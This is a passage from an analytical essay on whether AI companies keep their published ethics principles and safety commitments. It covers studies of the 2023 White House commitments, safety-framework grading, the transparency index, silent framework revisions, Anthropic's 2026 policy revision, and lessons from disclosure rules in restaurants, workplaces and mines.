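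King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies in a sample of 1,500, allowing for plant size and product type, as Lenox explained in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Members reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. They also say that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because once every company has adopted it, outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. Companies did not join at random, so the comparison can't prove that the code made anyone worse, but it is good evidence that an unenforced code doesn't reliably make its members better than other companies.

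### What would count as evidence

Slow progress doesn't prove that the chemical companies were insincere. King and Lenox point out that naivety, as well as deception, can lead a company to adopt a code in name only. The same caution applies to accusations of ethics washing in AI, which often rest on little more than a vague document and a later scandal.

The clearest evidence would be internal papers showing that a company published its principles to head off a bill and never planned to act on them. Outsiders rarely get such papers, so they usually have to look at conduct. A company would look suspicious if it promised outside testing, put no staff or money into it, and then lobbied against a law requiring the same tests. Lobbying alone is weaker evidence, because a company might honestly think a bill is badly written. Vague wording is weak evidence too, since many people with different interests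 have to agree on these documents. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, notes that companies tend to prefer words like "safety" and "trust" to more political language about justice. Companies might choose those words to avoid hard questions, or because their engineers know how to work on safety.

A company can also break its promises because competition weakens ethical oversight that was real when the company set it up. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) calls this "ethics suppression". For example, a company might cut its safety team's time to review a model from six weeks to one after a rival announces a launch. The team still exists and the published principles haven't changed, but the team can no longer stop anything. The paper bases the idea on case studies of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using public documents and reports. These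 case studies can illustrate the process but can't show how common it is.

Whether a company breaks its principles out of insincerity or competitive pressure matters a lot for policy, though it may not matter to someone harmed by the model. Exposing hypocrisy won't help if the company's managers mean what they say but are afraid of losing to a competitor.

### Whether AI principles are useless

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further than Mittelstadt. Munn calls AI principles meaningless because companies can define words like "fairness" to suit products they have already designed. Munn also calls the principles isolated, because the industry and the education system mostly ignore ethics, and toothless. In 2019, for instance, Google announced an outside council that would have reviewed its AI projects but had no power to veto them.

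Munn cites interviews at five companies developing AI. All the participants said that ethics was important, but all of them answered no when the researchers asked whether their development practices took it into account. The interviews show how easily people can endorse a principle without using it, though five companies are a small sample and the interviews took place before large language models brought AI ethics much more attention.

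Munn argues that the principles are a "dangerous distraction" because they use up money and expertise that could go to better work. But Munn doesn't estimate how much money is involved or say where it would otherwise have gone. Work on principles can also contribute to laws, as the European guidelines did.

The philosopher Björn Lundgren has defended guidelines against Munn. Lundgren agrees that some are bad but thinks Munn cherry-picked them. Others are far more specific, including one with over 70 requirements. Lundgren also argues that a broad word like "fairness" can be useful, because no single measure of fairness suits every situation. A good guideline can make developers choose a measure and tell people which one they chose. Many guidelines already recommend Munn's alternatives, such as audits and consulting the people affected.

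Lundgren is right that vagueness can be fixed, but having many requirements doesn't necessarily fix it. One of the 70 requirements is that companies establish a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior", and it's hard to see how anyone could prove that a company had failed to do so. Guidelines already recommend audits, but that doesn't do much to answer Munn's complaint that companies can ignore the recommendation.

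Lundgren grants that guidelines have no force on their own but says this is no objection to guidelines as such, since enforcement can come from elsewhere. One example is the CE mark, with which manufacturers declare that a product meets European standards. Companies often certify their own products, and the system still works reasonably well. But authorities can take a falsely marked product off the market, so this self-certification is backed by law. Lundgren also suggests that companies could make legally binding announcements that they follow a guideline, which would make them liable if they didn't. That would give the guideline some force, at least for companies willing to make the announcement.

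Principles may also help by changing what developers regard as normal. For example, when the law requires doctors to get a patient's consent before an operation, a doctor who believes in patients' autonomy will check that the patient understands the risks, while one who doesn't may just collect a signature. Both obey the law, but the first doctor's patient is much better protected. In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) similarly wants AI ethics to concentrate on character, and proposes that organisations cultivate justice, honesty, responsibility and care in the people who build AI. Hagendorff's reason is that knowing about ethics doesn't seem to change behaviour much, and even professors of ethics behave no better than other people.

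This is probably good advice for a company that wants to behave well. Mittelstadt finds it unacceptable that the public must rely on developers' personal convictions, particularly when staff who put the public first may suffer serious consequences. A good culture can make a rule work better, but it can't replace the rule at a company whose managers don't want to follow it.

### Which remedy fits which criticism

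If the problem is that principles are vague, the remedy is a rule, because someone with authority has to decide which measure of fairness applies and how large a gap is too large. Auditors need that decision too. Munn wants such requirements backed by lawsuits, fines or bans.

Countering ethics washing also requires audits. Sincere and insincere companies publish much the same documents. An independent auditor can tell them apart, but the results must reach someone who can act on them. Audits help less with ethics suppression, because the company may already know that its safety team has lost influence. A rule that binds every competitor would be more useful there, since a safety team can more easily argue for a delay if rivals have to wait too.

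Because AI developers have no duty to the public, Mittelstadt suggests creating professional duties by licensing those who build high-risk systems, perhaps starting with public-sector systems such as facial recognition for the police. But a licence binds an individual, and the company usually decides whether to sell a harmful product. Mittelstadt therefore wants AI ethics to address businesses as well as the individuals who work for them.

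When nobody, including the developer, understands a system well enough to predict what it will do, more documents won't help. The remedy is to limit its use, and someone has to decide, preferably before release, whether people may use it at all.

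## Whether companies keep the commitments they publish

Outsiders can rarely watch a company decide whether to keep a commitment that has become expensive, so researchers have mostly scored companies on what they publish. The scores are generally low, which may mean that a company broke its commitments or only that it published no evidence that it kept them.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

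In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included having people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and protecting the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two people independently scored each company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

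The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. Companies did best where publishing also helps them sell. All 16 described what their models can do, but only two showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government, and only two showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. The average was 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. That average rises to 23% if Palantir, which the paper scores inconsistently, gets full marks.

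These figures don't measure how often companies broke their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its model weights well and still score zero if it didn't disclose how. It would also have a decent reason not to disclose the details, since they might help a thief.

Some scores are too generous. Companies with no audio or image models automatically passed the questions about watermarking audio and images, which helped raise the average on those questions to 92%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment to "protecting children" didn't specify what would be enough.

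It is also unclear whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies might have scored nearly as well without signing. Checking this would require a record of what each company was doing in June 2023, and nobody kept one. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did about each part of it and what they would have done anyway.

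### How much the safety frameworks promise

A company can easily keep a promise that doesn't require much. Twelve developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

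All twelve companies did badly at stating how much risk they would accept. They tend to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. If a company promises to hold back a model whose risks are severe, and also decides what counts as severe, it is very hard to show that it broke its promise. A company could instead commit not to release a model that adds more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Outsiders could then argue about whether that limit is too high, and whether the company's tests show that the model stays under it.

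Most of the frameworks were also weak on finding risks nobody has thought of yet. For models that might escape human control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. On major decisions such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider", and they often didn't make clear who had the final say.

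The grading is harsh, partly because the standard is a proposal by some of the same researchers, and partly because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best commitment any of its peers had made on each criterion. This makes it harder for a company to say that stronger commitments are unrealistic, although a rival's written commitment doesn't prove that the rival can keep it.

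Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than its document promises. They conclude that the frameworks are currently better suited to improving a company's own risk management than to letting outsiders hold it to account. Many of these commitments fail the first of the five conditions because they are too vague for anything to count as breaking them.

### Openness rose and then fell

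The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked companies' openness for longer than any comparable project. Researchers score each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 41 in 2025. In the latest edition, IBM scored 95, the highest so far, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

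Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers collected what ten companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to fill in a report, and the 14 that did revealed new information on an average of about 17 questions each. This suggests that some of the secrecy in 2023 was neglect that a request could fix.

The fall from 58 to 41 in 2025 exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers also changed their method. They wrote 55 new questions, revised 36 and kept only nine. They raised the standard for some answers and included Chinese companies for the first time. Only seven companies sent in reports, so the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Companies that prepare their own tend to score much higher.

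The conduct of individual companies is better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but not of its 2025 model. Half as many companies agreed to take part as the year before, and one that declined said its team was too busy. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most open in 2023 and the least open in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points in the last year alone. Companies could disclose less without any change in the law because they had never been obliged to answer.

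The information companies leave out has changed less than the averages. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) found that developers averaged 62% on describing their models' capabilities, but 24% on risks and 26% on what they did to reduce them. By 2025, most tested their main models for risks and published results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. They said least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

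### Changes that companies don't point out

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it. Developers often revise their safety frameworks, and someone who read last year's version may not know that a commitment is gone. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how many of these changes companies disclosed in their own accounts of the revisions.

Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks (43 files), including some that companies had replaced without changing the version number. For each revision, Zhu also collected any explanation the company had published, such as a list of changes, a blog post or a redline (a copy with every edit marked). The study traces 710 commitments across twelve revisions.

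A commitment is any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who carries it out
- how strongly it binds the company
- what the company will disclose
- what the company must do after a given result

Rewording a commitment without changing any of these doesn't count. A commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counts as weakened.

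Zhu classified each material change by whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. Meta wrote in its list of changes that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu counted that change as announced. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about improving its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve. It listed this as "adjusting the update cadence" without giving the direction, so the change was only partly announced. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and the change was classed as silent because none of the 12 items in OpenAI's list mentioned it.

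Zhu calculates two rates:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its framework when it revised version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. It announced 28 of them and made 27 silently. The other 31 were partly announced, meaning that the company mentioned them without making clear what had happened to the particular commitment. The share of silent changes is 67% (58 of 86) at the strict rate, which includes the partly announced changes, and 31% (27 of 86) at the lenient rate, which excludes them.

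Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account from the company. The other four were all by xAI, which published none.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
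| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The lenient rate seems the fairer measure of whether a company warned its readers at all, since someone who sees "adjusting the update cadence" at least knows where to look. The strict rate is closer to what a busy official needs, because it shows how often they would have to compare the two versions to find out what changed.

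Across all twelve revisions, companies weakened, removed or moved to another document 75% of the existing commitments they materially changed. They also added 173 new commitments, and if those count as material changes, the share falls to about 48%. A simple count can't show whether the new commitments were worth as much as the old ones.

Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the same pattern held in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient measure, the figures were nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned the general subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to say clearly what had changed. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write these accounts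 may just be more interested in what they have added.

### How far to trust the silent revision figures

The most serious limitation is that no human other than Zhu classified the changes. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the first round of classification and all the reliability checks. Zhu, who wrote the rules and had a hypothesis about the result, settled the disputed cases. Agreement among models shows that the rules are fairly clear, but the models could all make the same mistakes. They were also judging their own developer along with its competitors.

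The models' answers mostly matched Zhu's on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less so on whether the company had announced it. Two further Claude models scored about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. Rechecking the disputed cases reduced the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate therefore looks more stable, though a team of human coders might still change either figure.

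The rates also depend on how finely the document is divided. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. There is no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high. Still, Zhu published the classifications with the exact passages, so anyone who doubts one can check it.

Zhu proposes a duty to enumerate, which would require a company to list every material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthened or weakened it. California's SB 53 already requires companies to publish a justification for material changes, but a company can explain why it changed a document without listing what it changed. In the one revision where Zhu tested a redline in full, the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's written summaries omitted or only partly disclosed two of them.

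Disclosing what changed in each revision would take companies little work, since the people revising a document know what they are editing. A redline alone might not be enough, because a company could bury the important edits among trivial ones. Requiring the company to state whether each change strengthens or weakens a commitment would help. But like other disclosure duties, this one wouldn't stop a company from weakening its commitments.

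### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic's change to its policy on pausing is the best-known example of a company loosening a safety commitment. The company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. Under version 2.2, if a model in training became about as capable as one that needed a higher level of security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. The company had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

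Version 3.0 dropped that general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead.

Zhu counts the change to the pause commitment as announced, because Anthropic explained it at length. This shows a weakness of counting changes, since the most important one in the document was among the 28 that the company disclosed properly. One of the silent changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Earlier, in October 2024, Anthropic had weakened a commitment to pause scaling when it couldn't meet its safety requirements, promising instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account.

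Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for version 3.0. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted on safety more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might not be able to achieve alone some of the protections Anthropic had planned for more capable models, such as security that could stop the most capable state hackers.

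Competition connects these reasons. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the policy organisation GovAI, summarise the company's argument that if Anthropic paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

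Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added two kinds of document. A roadmap lists safety goals that the company says are not hard commitments, though it will publicly grade itself on them. Risk reports, published every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and explain its decisions to go ahead. Outside experts must review these reports, but only in certain circumstances.

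Anthropic has therefore replaced a promise about its actions with promises about what it will disclose. If it described a model as unacceptably dangerous in a risk report and released it anyway, the public would know more than under the old policy but might be no safer. The reports also have gaps. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) note in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that key sections of the risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model released in April 2026, remained redacted, even though they consider this the most cooperative disclosure they could find.

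### Whether the revision broke a promise

Part of the dispute is about how firm the old commitment was. From its second version, the policy included a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. He also accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

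In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that people should expect a completely new kind of risk policy to change dramatically, and asked for more specific evidence of who had promised what.

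The footnote makes it hard to prove that Anthropic violated its policy as written. But a commitment that a company can withdraw whenever keeping it becomes too burdensome gives outsiders very little protection, even if the company is honest about withdrawing it. The company also benefited because people remembered a much stronger commitment than the one with the footnote.

Williams and Freund make the best case for the revision. If Anthropic had reached a threshold with inadequate safeguards, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the footnote to continue. Using the footnote would have given it a reason to argue that its model added little danger, even if that was false. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they think it was better to drop the commitment to pause openly. They were critical of the revision at first but became more positive, mainly because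 of the roadmap and the risk reports.

This is a good argument for being honest, but making it means admitting that the voluntary commitment probably wouldn't have worked when it was most needed. Williams and Freund similarly argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

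Some companies had already made their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors have already released. If several companies have rules like these, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their safeguards.

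### How to tell learning from retreat

Revising a safety policy can be a good sign. For example, a company might require stronger safeguards for any model that passes a biology quiz, then find that harmless models pass it too. The company should then change the test. Replacing the quiz with a realistic laboratory trial, and keeping the safeguards until the results are in, would show that the company had learned from the finding. Dropping the safeguards along with the quiz would just save money, even if the company gave a scientific reason for it.

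Anthropic's revision reflects both new evidence and commercial pressure. The difficulty of testing for biological risk is a real finding, and the company applied its stronger safeguards in May 2025 while it was still uncertain about the danger. But such uncertainty may be a reason to pause sooner, and it doesn't justify dropping the promise to pause. Anthropic's reasons for dropping that promise were mostly about competitors and cost.

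The timing of revisions would help show whether companies are retreating from their commitments or learning. They are probably retreating if they usually loosen a threshold in the weeks before one of their models would cross it, while learning is more likely if revisions follow new research and have little to do with upcoming releases. Anthropic says that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds and that it restructured its policy before reaching the higher levels, which fits either explanation. An outsider would need the dates of the internal test results and of the first drafts of the revision to tell which is right.

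Another useful question is whether companies tighten their commitments when they learn a risk is worse than they thought. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy materially changed 60 existing commitments and strengthened only four of them, though it also added 26 new ones. A company that was only correcting mistakes would probably have found more commitments that were too weak.

The best evidence would come from comparing a company's conduct before and after a revision, including how long it tested its models, how many people worked on security, and how often a safety team delayed a release. If these stayed the same or improved, the weaker wording might not matter much. Researchers could also check whether Anthropic meets its roadmap goals as first written or makes them easier when it falls behind. The version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows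 four more revisions to the main policy by July 2026, so someone would need to keep the old copies. Companies hold the records of testing, staffing and delays, and none of the studies described here had access to them.

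## Whether disclosure changes conduct: evidence from other industries

Laws that make companies disclose facts about their AI are too new for anyone to know much about their effects. But for decades governments have made restaurants, mines and factories disclose their safety records, and researchers have measured the effects. The results are mixed, and we can check whether the reasons disclosure succeeded or failed in those industries also apply to AI.

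### How disclosure is supposed to work

Disclosure usually changes a company's conduct by way of other people. Fung, Graham and Weil's book *Full Disclosure* (2007), which analyses eighteen disclosure policies, calls this process the "action cycle". An earlier paper, Fung, Weil and colleagues' *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004), divides it into six steps:

1. The government requires companies to disclose something.
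2. The companies publish new information.
3. People notice the information and take it into account.
4. They act differently, for example by buying from someone else.
5. The companies notice this and work out why.
6. The companies change what they do.

The cycle by which disclosure changes conduct can break at any step. It broke at step four when American employers were required to label hazardous substances at work. The labels had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to choose from and little power to change their workplaces.

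In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Several states made hospitals disclose their errors, but by 2004 these laws had proved ineffective. Errors are hard to detect because few people are present when one happens, and it can take an expert investigation to tell an error from an unavoidable complication. Even where hospital report cards existed, most patients ignored them and asked their doctor or family instead.

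Companies can also respond to disclosure rules in ways that defeat the rules' purpose. After the government made American factories report their toxic emissions, they released less of the listed chemicals, but some switched to unlisted ones that may have been more toxic. Others only changed how they estimated the figures. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish between a policy that changes what companies do and one that achieves its aim.

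Companies sometimes respond to disclosure requirements before any information is published. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic emissions nearly a year before the first figures came out, presumably because they could guess how the public would react.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, a county ordinance began requiring restaurants to display their latest health inspection grade, an A, B or C, in the window. Inspectors had already been visiting for years, so the main change was that customers could see the result.

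Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied inspection scores and sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score before the cards were introduced, but afterwards an A grade brought in 5% more revenue than a B on average.

Scores might have risen only because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could drive away a restaurant's customers. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions and found that the cards had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

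The 20% figure became very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades, and people cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. But the figure did not hold up when Ho and colleagues re-examined it.

Jin and Leslie had compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California, using other digestive illnesses as a second comparison. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, and that illness then fell across the region. When they applied the original method to Southern California counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

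The original calculation also assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but they were moving in opposite directions. Ho and colleagues dropped this assumption and added infections from campylobacter, a leading cause of food poisoning. For 1995–1999, the estimated fall from compulsory grades was about 26% with the assumption and about 10% without it. The 10% fall is too small to distinguish from chance.

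In their 2019 reply, published under the same title, Jin and Leslie stand by their original conclusion but accept that the fall in illness in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but it can't explain why illness had been falling since about 1994.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the scores or the revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers responded to the grades. It is less clear that kitchens became cleaner, because without the fall in illness, generous inspectors may again explain the higher scores. Fung, Graham and Weil's Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient over time, and that grading led to grade inflation in San Diego.

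Small changes in how information is presented can have large effects. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A warning message shown only for the worst-scoring restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

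### Publicity for safety violations

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year. In 2009 OSHA adopted a common rule for publicizing violations. If an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, OSHA sent a press release to local newspapers and the industry's trade press.

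The cutoff created something close to an experiment. A factory with $41,000 in fines is probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this to measure how other workplaces reacted. After a press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations, and serious accidents fell too. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. A 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so the number depends heavily on the method, but the effect is large by either estimate.

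This improvement occurred only where unions were strong. Johnson measured their strength by local union membership and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions. Where unions were weak, employers saw the same kind of press release, but compliance didn't improve. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the most likely explanation is that bad publicity gives workers leverage and a union helps them use it.

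A US rule on mine safety reporting provides a test of publicity by itself, because the information it covered was already public. Since 2000, regulators had posted each mine's violations on a website that few people visited. After the Upper Big Branch mine disaster killed 29 miners in April 2010, Congress required companies that file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in them.

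*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 companies affected with mines whose owners don't file such reports. Citations for violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Labour productivity in coal mines also fell, at a cost of about 0.9% of revenue. The fall in productivity is a reason to believe the other figures, since a company that had only improved its paperwork would have had no reason to mine more slowly.

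Larger companies might have become more careful after the disaster even without the reports. Christensen and colleagues tested this by looking at a 2006 law that followed similar accidents and applied to every mine. Both groups of mines responded to it in the same way, which makes it more likely that the reports caused the difference after 2010.

Investors seem to be part of the explanation. When a company announced that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines, its shares fell 0.41% on average. Mutual funds also sold some of their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investing.

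### When disclosure does nothing or backfires

Professional advisers often have to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a commission on the product they recommend. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make matters worse, because people don't discount the advice as much as they should and advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing.

Suppose an adviser on commission would normally overstate an investment's value by $1,000, and the client would believe it. After disclosing the commission, the adviser overstates the value by $2,000, either because they expect the client to discount the advice or because they feel that having warned the client entitles them to exaggerate more. If the client subtracts only $500, they now overvalue the investment by $1,500. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both motives in further experiments in *When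 Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

In some experiments, feedback, sanctions or social norms reduce this harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments with good results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain has a stake in this dispute because he co-authored the original experiments, and laboratory studies of personal advice are weaker evidence about companies than the records of actual mines. But it seems important that a diner who sees a C grade knows roughly how bad the inspection was, while a client who hears about a commission doesn't know how much it has distorted the advice.

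Responsible Care, the chemical industry's unenforced code, reveals even less about individual companies. King and Lenox, who followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as one would expect if some joined for the reputation. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The safest conclusion is that the code did not speed up members' reductions.

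The code had better results for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants and found that it improved safety. One plausible reason is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the company. If so, a voluntary code may help companies do what is already in their interest.

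The American nuclear industry also regulated itself, apparently with more success. King and Lenox point out that it had fewer companies and less competition, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a plant that ignored the industry's own institute. The institute twice passed its assessments to the Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

### What the successful policies had in common

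| Policy | What readers could compare | Who could act | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | A letter in the window | Diners | County inspectors | Higher scores; effect on illness disputed |
| Press releases about violations | Fines and violations | Workers with strong unions | OSHA, with power to fine | 73% fewer violations nearby |
| Mine-safety records | Citations at each company's mines | Investors | Federal inspectors, with power to fine or close mines | 13% fewer injuries |
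| Conflict-of-interest disclosure | Nothing about the size of the bias | The person receiving advice | Nobody, if disclosure is the only safeguard | Advice can become more biased |
| Responsible Care | Very little | Other members, through peer pressure | Nobody outside the company | No faster fall in pollution |

The three successful policies had nearly all the desirable features and the other two had very few, so comparing the five can't establish which feature matters most. Differences within the studies are more informative. OSHA's inspectors, fines and press releases were much the same in areas with strong and weak unions, so it seems to matter a great deal whether the people who read the news have any power. In mining, inspections, fines and online records had existed for a decade, and injuries still fell when the same facts appeared in a document that investors already read.

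All three successes also added publicity to an existing system of inspections. They are good evidence that disclosure makes inspection more effective, but they don't show that disclosure works when companies report their own figures and nobody checks them, as happens under most AI guidelines.

The Los Angeles study gives some support to voluntary disclosure. In cities that hadn't yet adopted the ordinance, restaurants received a grade but could choose whether to display it, and the effects were nearly as large as in cities where display was compulsory. Jin and Leslie warn that restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon. Still, once diners know that every restaurant has a grade, they may suspect that one without a card in the window did badly. Voluntary display works this way only if someone independent has graded every restaurant on the same scale.

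### Hiring tools

A hiring tool could have a measure almost as simple as a restaurant grade, such as women's pass rate divided by men's for each type of job. The software vendor in the earlier example had a figure of 60% for supervisor jobs. If the vendor had to print that figure at the top of every job advertisement, applicants would easily understand it.

Job applicants would have trouble acting on disclosures about a hiring tool. The employer chooses the tool, so an applicant can avoid it only by giving up on the job, much as workers who read the labels on hazardous chemicals may have to quit to avoid them. Applicants also rarely have a union to negotiate for them, and OSHA's press releases had no measurable effect where unions were weak.

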